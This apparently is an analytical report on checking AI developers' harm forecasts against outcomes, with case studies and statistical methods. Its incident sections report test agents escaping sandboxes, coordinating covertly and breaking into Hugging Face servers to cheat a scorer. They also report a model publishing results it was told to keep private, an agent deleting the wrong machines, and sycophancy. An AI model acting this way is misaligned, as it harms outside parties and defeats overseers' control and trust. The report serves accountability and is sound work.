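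The gap between workers' gains and their firm's can be much wider. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR, which investigated the company for 11 weeks, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty.

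Yet a doubling was more than some forecasters had expected. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If the two figures measure the same thing, his forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. Outsiders can't check METR's figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A gain to Anthropic may also not be a gain to society, since its own chief executive has called for AI development to slow down.

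### A hospital model with a published accuracy figure

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores hospital patients on their risk of developing sepsis. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

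In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked that figure on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported an accuracy of 0.63. The model produced alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of the 2,552 who had sepsis.

A correct alert is useful only if doctors aren't already treating the patient. Of the 6,971 patients the model flagged, 183 (one in 38) had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time. Those patients would have benefited only if the alert had changed their treatment.

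Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when staff responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. A hospital that wanted to catch sepsis before its staff did would still have bought the model based on a figure that didn't measure whether it could do that.

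Epic released a second version in 2022, and later testing supported its claims for that version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, where Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. All four had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so it may be less accurate at other hospitals. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The study didn't test whether the model saves lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

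Epic sells other predictive models. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's accuracy figures with outside results.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Patient getting worse | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
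| Return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |

A hospital could use these six models as a small reference class for the next model. Three of them came within 0.03 of Epic's figure and the other three fell short by at least 0.13, so subtracting the median shortfall of 0.08 (using the middle of Epic's range for sepsis) would have been a poor correction for all six. The hospital would do better to ask how Epic defined the outcome and whether the test patients resembled the hospital's own.

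### Rail passengers and road traffic

Transport planners have forecast benefits for much longer. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005, reposted 2013) compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 projects in 14 countries. Rail passenger forecasts were 106% too high on average, which means actual traffic was 51% below forecast. Including two unusual German lines reduces these figures to 65% and 40%. The forecasts did not improve over 30 years. The researchers counted passengers in the first year, so a line that filled up slowly would look worse than it later became.

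Road traffic was 9.5% above forecast on average, but half of the road forecasts were too high or too low by more than 20%. The researchers think politics explains more of the error in rail forecasts than in road forecasts, because high passenger forecasts help promoters get their lines approved.

Benefits can also exceed a forecast because the forecaster's data are out of date. Danish planners adjusted their models to the drop in traffic during the oil crises of the 1970s and kept the same assumptions after traffic recovered, so their forecasts were far too low. A forecaster who used METR's 2025 trial to predict the benefits of a 2026 model could make the same mistake.

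Rail projects also cost more than planned, by 44.7% on average in Flyvbjerg's earlier figures. Suppose planners expect a line to return $2 of benefits for every $1 of cost. Correcting only the cost lowers the return to $1.38, which still looks worthwhile. If benefits fall in proportion to passenger numbers, correcting both gives about $0.67. This is a rough estimate because the two averages come from different sets of projects, but it suggests that Flyvbjerg's method of correcting forecasts by past errors should cover benefits as well as costs.

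### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that people will use a new model a billion times over ten months, and that each use is worth $0.10 to them after subtracting the price and the cost of checking the output. The benefit is $100 million. If one use in 100,000 causes $2,000 of harm, there will be 10,000 such cases, with a total harm of $20 million. The balance is $80 million in favour of release.

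The developer can then work out how far the harm rate could exceed the forecast before the balance turned negative:

break-even multiple = benefit per use ÷ (harm rate × cost per harm) = 0.10 ÷ (0.00001 × 2,000) = 5

If the benefit per use is only half the forecast, the multiple falls to 2.5. A developer can calculate this multiple without knowing how often the model will be used, because the number of uses cancels out. An error of 1.5 times in the harm forecast, the median in OpenAI's deployment simulations, would still leave a net benefit. A 21-fold error, like the one for fake searches, would raise the cost of harm to $420 million and result in a net loss of $320 million.

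Forecasts of benefits need adverse scenarios too. People may adopt the model slowly, so that it gets half the expected uses. Review may become a bottleneck and halve the value of each use. Users may also trust wrong answers. If one use in 2,000 leads to a mistake that costs the user $100, the total loss is $50 million, which the table subtracts from the benefits.

| Scenario | Benefits ($ million) | Harms ($ million) | Balance ($ million) |
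|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 100 | 20 | +80 |
| Slow adoption | 50 | 10 | +40 |
| Review bottleneck | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| Users trust wrong answers | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| Review bottleneck and wrong answers | 0 | 20 | −20 |

Slow adoption reduces the harms as well as the benefits, so its effect looks mild, but it is worse when there are fixed costs. If customers had to spend $50 million adapting their systems before anyone could use the model, the $40 million net benefit would become a $10 million loss.

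The bottleneck and the wrong answers make the harms outweigh the benefits only when they occur together, but this could easily happen because overworked reviewers miss more mistakes. User surveys might not reveal the problem, since the programmers in METR's first trial still thought AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down.

A developer should also measure benefits and harms against the same alternative. If people would otherwise use a rival's model worth $0.08 a use, this release adds only $0.02 a use, or $20 million in total. A developer that measured benefits against having no AI, but harms against the rival's model, could claim the full $100 million in benefits and perhaps no added harm.

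### Objections to adding up benefits and harms

In the example, businesses might receive the $100 million while strangers who never agreed to this lose the $20 million, perhaps because criminals use the model to defraud them. Defenders of adding up gains and losses in this way reply that the winners could pay each victim $2,000 and still be $80 million better off. Critics answer that victims gain nothing unless someone actually pays them, and that they can rarely show which model the criminal used. A developer could meet part of this objection by putting two cents per use into a compensation fund, which would cover the expected losses. It should at least report each group's gains and losses separately, since the total doesn't show them.

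Money can't compensate for every harm. Suppose one use in ten million also leads to someone's death, for 100 deaths in total. A developer that releases the model for a net benefit of $80 million is accepting one death for every $800,000. People who favour pricing such harms say that every decision implies such a price, and that writing it down lets others object. For example, a government that would spend $10 million to prevent one road death should reject this release. Opponents of pricing reply that people may accept a risk to their own lives in return for money, but this doesn't entitle a company to impose the risk on others. They would set a limit on deaths that no amount of convenience could override.

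A limit is also more practical for catastrophes, because weighing benefits against harms requires probabilities that nobody can estimate well. A 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $100 million, which would wipe out the benefits. At 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is $10 million and the balance stays positive. Developers have no test that can reliably distinguish these two probabilities. But a limit of zero deaths would rule out a medical model that contributed to one death and prevented a thousand.

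Developers who want to release a model early can object that caution has a price too, because people lose the benefits while they wait. The size of that loss depends on what the developer might learn in the meantime. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the harm rate is really 21 times the forecast. Releasing the model now has an expected balance of 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 320 = $40 million. The developer could instead run a test that would reliably detect the problem, and withhold the model if it found one. If each month of testing loses a tenth of the uses, the expected balance after d months is

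0.9 × 80 × (1 − d/10)

in millions of dollars. A one-month delay gives about $65 million, much better than releasing immediately, and testing remains worthwhile for up to about 4.4 months.

Supporters of early release can fairly reply that few tests are that reliable, and that a patient who needed the model last month can't benefit from it now. Supporters of waiting can reply that people would postpone many uses rather than give them up, and that some harms are irreversible. A limited release avoids some of this conflict. In the first million uses, the developer should see about ten harms if its forecast is right and about 210 if the rate is 21 times higher, provided that someone notices the harms and reports them. The harms would cost the victims about $20,000 in the first case and $420,000 in the second.

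## How past forecasts of harm compare with what happened

A limited release tests a single forecast. A reviewer deciding how far to trust a developer's next forecast can check how its earlier ones turned out. This is called a backtest.

### How to backtest a developer

The reviewer starts by collecting every dated claim about harm in the developer's system cards, risk reports and launch announcements, because people mostly remember the failures. The reviewer then restates each claim so that events could contradict it, finds out what happened, and scores the claim as right, wrong or uncheckable.

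The way a reviewer rewords a developer's statement as a forecast can decide how it scores. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card, dated 9 July 2026, that in cybersecurity tests GPT-5.6 Sol could not attack well-defended targets from start to finish on its own. A reviewer might turn this into the forecast "no GPT-5.6 agent will break into a well-defended company this year without a person directing it", or narrow it by adding "using only methods it found itself". Within a week, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and another OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At least one GPT-5.6 agent ran code there using a method that the other model had found first. The broad forecast therefore looks wrong, but the narrow one may still be right. The reviewer should write the forecasts before looking up the outcomes, to avoid choosing the version that gives the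 preferred score.

Outcomes can take months to become public. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and published them. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later, so a reviewer who scored its claims after one month would have missed the incident.

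Suppose a reviewer collects 20 claims and finds that six were right, two were wrong and 12 could not be checked. Two of the eight checkable claims, or 25%, were wrong, and the share for all 20 could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. The reviewer should publish all three counts, because the developer could truthfully announce that only 10% of its claims were found to be wrong.

A reviewer who starts from the developer's claims can find harms that happened more or less often than predicted, but will miss harms that no claim covered. To find those, the reviewer also has to list the serious incidents and check whether an earlier claim covered each one.

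### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast of harm may prompt precautions that prevent the harm. Suppose a developer forecasts 100 successful frauds, adds a filter in response, and then counts 20. If the filter's log shows 80 blocked attempts that would have succeeded, the forecast was about right, even though it was five times the count. The developer can avoid this apparent error by forecasting both numbers, 100 without the filter and 20 with it. Prevented harm is harder to count when the precaution leaves no record, as when criminals don't try because the model has a reputation for refusing.

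If a developer withholds a model because of a forecast of harm, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in internal safety tests. The tests may have been accurate, or the model may have behaved worse in them than it would have with customers. Testing or releasing a later version such as GPT-6.2 Astra can't settle this, because it is a different model.

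Withholding models also distorts the forecasting record of the models a developer releases. Suppose ten models each have a true rate of 20 harms per 100,000 uses. The tests are wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so five models get a forecast of 10 and five get a forecast of 40. If the developer releases only the models with forecasts below 30, its public record consists of five forecasts of 10 and five outcomes of 20. The tests then appear to produce forecasts that are consistently too low, even though half of the ten forecasts were too high.

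Doubling the forecast is still the right correction for the next model that passes. For a model that fails with a forecast of 40, doubling would give 80, four times the true rate. A reviewer can therefore use the public record to correct forecasts for models the developer wants to release, but not to find out how often the developer withholds a model unnecessarily.

### GPT-3 and the misuse OpenAI feared most

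OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, an early language model, in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares the misuse the company had expected with what it had found by March 2022. OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) and had designed its rules and detection systems around risks such as misleading political text. It then caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including writing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

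OpenAI failed to anticipate some of this misuse and underestimated how common other kinds would be. It didn't say which examples were unforeseen and which were only more common than expected, and it gave no counts for any of them. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had focused too narrowly on one danger, but couldn't calculate by what factor its forecasts were wrong.

The warnings about influence operations might have helped to prevent them, since OpenAI reviewed how customers planned to use GPT-3 and limited how much they could use it. Another precaution, a cap on the length of GPT-3's output, probably made little difference. OpenAI had introduced the cap because people running earlier campaigns had written long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that such limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to believe that short posts promoting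 misleading content might be the greater risk.

The unexpected kinds of misuse may have been even more common than OpenAI realised, because a detection system built to find political text is likely to miss more misuse of other kinds.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited outside forecasters to study whether the release would speed up a race between AI developers. According to the GPT-4 system card, they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, as would publicising the release less than GPT-3's. OpenAI didn't wait the six months. Rival models followed, but nobody knows how many would have appeared if it had waited, so the forecast about waiting can't be checked. A forecast about the release OpenAI chose, such as how many rival models would be as capable as GPT-4 within a year, could have been scored. If the forecasters made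 one, the system card doesn't include it.

The same card reported that evaluators from the Alignment Research Center found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at copying themselves, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. This prediction seems to have held, as there appears to be no public case of GPT-4 doing these things on its own. But GPT-4 mostly answered questions in a chat window, so the prediction was fairly safe and is weak evidence that similar assessments of later agents are reliable.

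On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a later model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company reported in May that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

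OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the problem before. Applying a safety factor to the existing test results would not have revealed it. The flattery may even have raised the update's ratings in the user trial, since people who enjoy flattery tend to rate it highly. OpenAI later promised to add tests for flattery, which would help prevent the same failure but would not detect other failures it doesn't test for.

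### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they began reaching it on 8 July through a shared server that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

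Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined what the agents did. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

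The GPT-5.6 system card came out one day after the escape began. The table scores some of its claims about GPT-5.6 Sol.

| OpenAI's claim on 9 July | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sol will take severe unrequested actions more often than GPT-5.5 in coding work by OpenAI staff | OpenAI saw a rise of similar size | Right |
| In tests, Sol could not attack well-defended targets from start to finish on its own | A Sol agent ran code at Hugging Face, using another model's method | Depends on the wording |
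| OpenAI had not seen Sol act as part of a broader misaligned plan | Sol agents took part in a shared effort to cheat the test | Uncheckable without a severity rating for those actions |
| If an attacker completes one step, safeguards will still prevent severe harm | OpenAI had turned key safeguards off for the test | Uncheckable |

The successful forecast was useful. In one case behind it, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, and when Sol couldn't find them, it deleted work on three others. But OpenAI published the prediction and the outcome in the same document, so readers can't confirm that the prediction came first.

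A reviewer who looked only at these four claims would find no clear failure and would miss most of what went wrong. OpenAI opened the card with its six most important findings, which cover attackers who misuse the models and coding agents that exceed a user's instructions, but not agents that escape from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI did list the underlying tendency, warning that Sol could be too persistent. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-5.6*, called Sol's willingness to override users' restrictions worrying in practice. But OpenAI made no forecast for the setting in which this tendency did the most harm.

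The card also didn't cover the model mainly responsible. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and so had no reason to describe in a system card.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gave the August version of Sol the same "High" rating for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". That rating is defensible if the research model did most of the work in the incident. But OpenAI concluded from it that agents working together can successfully attack well-defended systems, which is close to its definition of "Critical". An outsider could reasonably ask whether the research model had already reached "Critical" in July, two months before OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating.

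### Harm during testing and harm after release

OpenAI argues that the incident is a poor guide to what its products will do. It ran the tests without the filters and standing instructions that customers' versions have. When it later repeated such tests with the product's software and instructions, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. These experiments were preliminary, and the outside investigators did not examine the safeguards. Even if the rate did fall 100-fold, there would be just as many incidents if customers ran 100 times as many such tasks.

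Customers would seldom recreate the conditions of the test, in which agents worked for a very long time, shared a server, and often had tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

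A developer needs a separate forecast for testing, such as "no agent under test will reach the internet without permission in the next month". OpenAI had enough information to make one. An agent first tried to get out through the shared server on 8 May, agents succeeded on 26 May, and they took administrative control of the server on 26 June. The last two events fell within the 60 days before testing resumed on 7 July, which suggests a rate of about one a month. If such events occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the next month is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. The forecaster would still have had to guess whether the next escape would harm another company.

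Nobody seems to have put this record together in time. When staff investigated an alert on 27 June, they traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later with new restrictions. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how important the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some could have led it to respond earlier.

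The two investigations disagree about why the agents attacked, which matters for the next forecast. OpenAI describes them as trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, and mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to reject answers they had obtained by cheating, although Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI had set up no such check. Keeping solutions off outside servers should make another such attack much less likely if OpenAI is right, but would leave the main motive in place if Wijk and colleagues are.

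### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, three weeks after publishing its case for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic raised its broad misalignment rating, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR observed that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had disclosed cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks.

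The change doesn't show that the earlier rating was wrong. Suppose "very low" meant a 1% chance of a serious break-in over six months, and "low" meant 5%. A reader who was 80% confident in the 1% figure, and otherwise believed the 5%, should be only 44% confident after one break-in:

0.8 × 0.01 ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.44

One incident would be a good reason to raise the rating, but the original estimate would still have nearly even odds of being right. These odds are invented. Anthropic's ratings also concern the risk of catastrophe, and a break-in is at most an early sign of one, so a backtest would have to score a rating of "very low" as uncheckable.

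A reviewer should also not count the ratings of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 as independent forecasts, because the case for Opus 5 rested partly on its similarity to Fable 5. If the assessment of Fable 5 was too optimistic, the assessment of Opus 5 probably was too.

Anthropic deserves some credit for changing its rating publicly within weeks. If reviewers treat every revision as an admission of failure, developers will have a reason to keep outdated ratings.

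### Setting the safety margin from past errors

Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, the safety margin in Measure 4.1 should reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other things, but the Code gives no formula for this.

One approach is to divide each past outcome by its forecast, then multiply new forecasts by a margin large enough to have covered most of those ratios. For seven of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts, including those for harassment and fake searches, the ratios from smallest to largest were 0.8, 1.0, 1.6, 1.7, 2.5, 3.0 and 20.7. If the next ratio is equally likely to take any of the eight places in that order, a margin of about 3 leaves a two in eight chance that the corrected forecast is still too low, and a margin of about 21 leaves a one in eight chance. These seven are not a random sample of the 20 forecasts, so the numbers only illustrate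 the method.

A developer might accept a margin of 3 for a minor fault that it can fix later, but seven cases are too few to give the confidence needed for a severe harm. To reduce the chance of an underestimate to 5% with this method, a developer would need at least 19 past forecasts and a margin equal to the largest error among them.

No multiple of past errors can correct for a harm that was missing from the list, because any multiple of zero is still zero. The developer can combine the margin with the earlier correction for incidents that its scenarios missed:

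forecast with margin = forecast × margin for wrong rates ÷ share of past incidents covered

For a forecast of 10 incidents, a margin of 3 and coverage of 60%, the adjusted forecast is 10 × 3 ÷ 0.6 = 50 incidents. A developer with a limit of 40 incidents should not release the model as planned, even though its original forecast was well below the limit. The margin must be calculated from listed harms only, or the adjustment counts unlisted harms twice.

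A developer with no checkable forecasts has no ratios to use. A regulator could give it the largest margin that any comparable developer needs. A small default margin would benefit developers who make their forecasts vague.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. These conditions are most useful when each is an event that staff will notice and specifies what they should do in response. For OpenAI's tests, two conditions could have been "an agent reaches the internet without permission" and "agents in separate runs exchange messages". An OpenAI team observed both around 26 May. If the company had promised to stop testing when either happened, staff would have had a rule to follow about a month before the alert on 27 June.

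This description is easy to write in hindsight, and a developer can only list conditions it thinks of. The Code also requires the description in a report due before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI apparently would not have had to write one for a research model it never planned to sell.

### Who can check forecasts now

The METR and Redwood investigation is the most detailed outside check of any case here, but OpenAI set its dates and questions. These excluded the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that any removal important to their conclusions is noted there. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

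The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read, and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they tried not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the investigation criticised OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Such logs would give reviewers the base rates that OpenAI lacked in July.

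American law does little to help outsiders check developers' forecasts. According to Transformer, California requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally, but they file these reports privately. From January 2028, Illinois will require audits of whether a company follows its own safety plan, but these audits won't assess whether the plan is good. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had made every forecast it promised without checking whether any came true. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks the laws of California, New York and Illinois would not require developers to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

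The EU's AI Office is better placed to compare forecasts with outcomes. Under the Code, developers must give it their safety frameworks, which include estimates of when they expect to build a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. These estimates are easy to score because the developer itself has to decide when a model reaches a tier. For example, if a developer predicted in July 2026 that its first top-tier model was a year away, then built one that September, its estimate would be off by about ten months. The measure that requires these estimates doesn't require anyone to publish a score.

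Under the Code, independent evaluators who get access to a model after its release can also publish their findings, and the developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These findings help test forecasts about products, but they come too late for harm during testing.

All of these checks would be more reliable if the developer registered its forecasts with someone independent before the outcomes were known, as researchers do with plans for medical trials. If the forecasts are confidential, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can later recompute from the file to confirm that it hasn't changed. The developer also has to declare how many forecasts it has registered and reveal all of them by a fixed date. Otherwise, it could register one forecast of 10 incidents and another of 100, and publish only the more accurate one.

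OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts and has promised to prioritize checking earlier estimates in future system cards. Registration can't stop a developer from choosing only easy questions, which is a reason for outsiders to write some of the questions and register their own forecasts.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had got wrong before joining the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. For example, she had assumed that a few agents escaped separately and wanted the answers to their tasks. She then predicts that advanced agents will likely be able to run covertly and persistently inside an AI company within six months (by the end of February 2027). To score this forecast, a reviewer would first need her to put a number on "likely". Someone would then have to test agents in a controlled setting, because a lack of known cases could mean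 that agents couldn't do it, never tried, or did it unnoticed.

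## Assumptions that fail when there is no track record

Nobody has recorded a catastrophe caused by the release of an AI model. How much a developer can infer from this about its next release depends on assumptions that forecasters rarely write down, any of which can fail.

### When old cases don't match the new one

Anyone who forecasts a new case from past ones assumes that the cases are interchangeable for the purpose of that forecast. Statisticians call cases exchangeable if knowing which result came from which case would not change the forecast.

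The assumption that past rates will continue failed badly for mammals. Steinhardt notes in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that, at the normal rate in the fossil record, about 4% of mammal species would have died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 34% did, and humans were probably the main cause. A forecast based on the old rate, which was accurate for a world without human hunters, would have been too low by a factor of more than eight.

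An old record can still provide some evidence after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much for a self-driving car that moves to an easier area, where 9% of driving scenarios are adverse instead of 14%. An assessor starts 80% confident that the car is safe enough. With 200 failure-free runs in the new area, a cautious calculation raises this to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free runs from the old area raises it only to about 89.9%, and further old runs would add very little. A new AI agent usually has more permissions than the last one, so it moves to a harder setting, and its developer could claim less than this from the old record.

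The way people use a model can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a translation model makes one serious error in every 10,000 texts. For two years people use it for menus and holiday emails, and nobody gets hurt. Then a software company connects it to a system that translates dosage instructions for 50,000 patients a month. Retesting would show the same error rate, but the model should now make about five serious errors a month in texts where an error can injure someone.

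### Unrecorded, shared and deliberate failures

Forecasters often assume that nearly all incidents have been recorded. In Steinhardt's data, catastrophes seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines do, although better technology should have made them rarer, so the most likely explanation is better record-keeping. Records of AI incidents are also incomplete. In mid-July 2026, for example, OpenAI's own records did not yet connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face.

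Two lists of incidents can help to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose a developer's log has 40 incidents, a public database has 30, and ten appear in both. The database then contains a quarter of the developer's incidents. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, there were about 120, twice the 60 on the two lists combined. This works only if the lists are independent. Conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low.

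Another common assumption is that failures are independent, but copies of one model share its faults. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about one company has a failure each day. If they all come from one shared fault, the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 companies have a failure on the same day about once every three years, and none do on the other days.

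After 100 days without a failure, the developer could report 100,000 failure-free company-days. At this failure rate, that record would be almost impossible if failures were independent, but it has a 90% chance of occurring with the shared fault, because the 100 days provide only 100 independent observations.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies how confident an assessor can be when test results may share a cause. It reaches the seemingly odd conclusion that after some failures, an assessor's confidence in a limit on the failure rate can approach certainty. A plausible reason is that an unbroken run of successes might have a single shared cause, while a mixture of successes and failures shows that the tests don't all pass or fail together.

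A system may have few recorded attacks because attackers haven't learned how to attack it yet. Suppose a fraud filter misses one trick, which 1% of fraudsters use in January. If that share doubles every month, it reaches 64% in July. A forecast that assumed July would match the average for January to March would be too low by a factor of about 27. Assuming that the doubling continues would also fail by August, when it would give a share of 128%, and the developer would probably have changed the filter by then.

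### What 30 clean releases show

Even if all these assumptions hold, a short record without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a developer has made 30 releases without a catastrophe. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the probability of a catastrophe per release, which is too high to be reassuring. To get a single estimate instead of a bound, the developer has to state how likely it thought a catastrophe was before the first release.

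A standard way to do this gives the chance of a catastrophe at the next release as

(k + a) ÷ (n + a + b)

where n is the number of releases, k is the number of catastrophes, and a and b describe the starting belief. Laplace's rule sets both a and b to 1, which treats every possible rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior sets both to ½, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. OpenAI's researchers used the Jeffreys version to estimate misbehaviour rates when the count might be zero. A developer could also start from the belief that catastrophes are rare, for example with a = 1 and b = 9,999.

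| Starting belief | Before any release | After 30 clean releases | After 300 clean releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 in 2 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 302 |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 2 | 1 in 62 | 1 in 602 |
| Catastrophes are rare | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,030 | 1 in 10,300 |

After 30 releases without a catastrophe, the Laplace estimate is about twice the Jeffreys estimate. More such releases lower both estimates, but the ratio is still about two after 300. It would be closer to one if catastrophes had occurred. Three in 30 releases would give a Laplace estimate of 12.5% and a Jeffreys estimate of 11.3%.

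The bottom row shows a bigger problem with relying on the record alone. A forecaster who already thought catastrophes were rare hardly changes their estimate after 30 releases without one. The Laplace and Jeffreys estimates fall a long way, mainly because both start from a 50% chance that the first release would be catastrophic, which few people believed. A forecaster therefore has to justify the starting estimate with an argument from outside the record, and that argument may be wrong.

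### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a developer argues that the risk of a catastrophe from its new model is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the risk if the argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

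If there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is, then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. About ten of the 11 come from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so making the model look even safer within the same argument would barely lower the total.

Error rates in published research help in judging whether 1% is a reasonable figure for the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious flaws is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained an error, though most were slips in rounding or copying.

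An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. The copying error in OpenAI's test of its simulation was a calculation error. Nuclear weapons designers made a modelling error before the Castle Bravo test of 1954. They understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Lord Kelvin had the wrong theory when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. A safety case for an AI model might also fail in its theory if it assumed that the model behaves the same in tests as in use.

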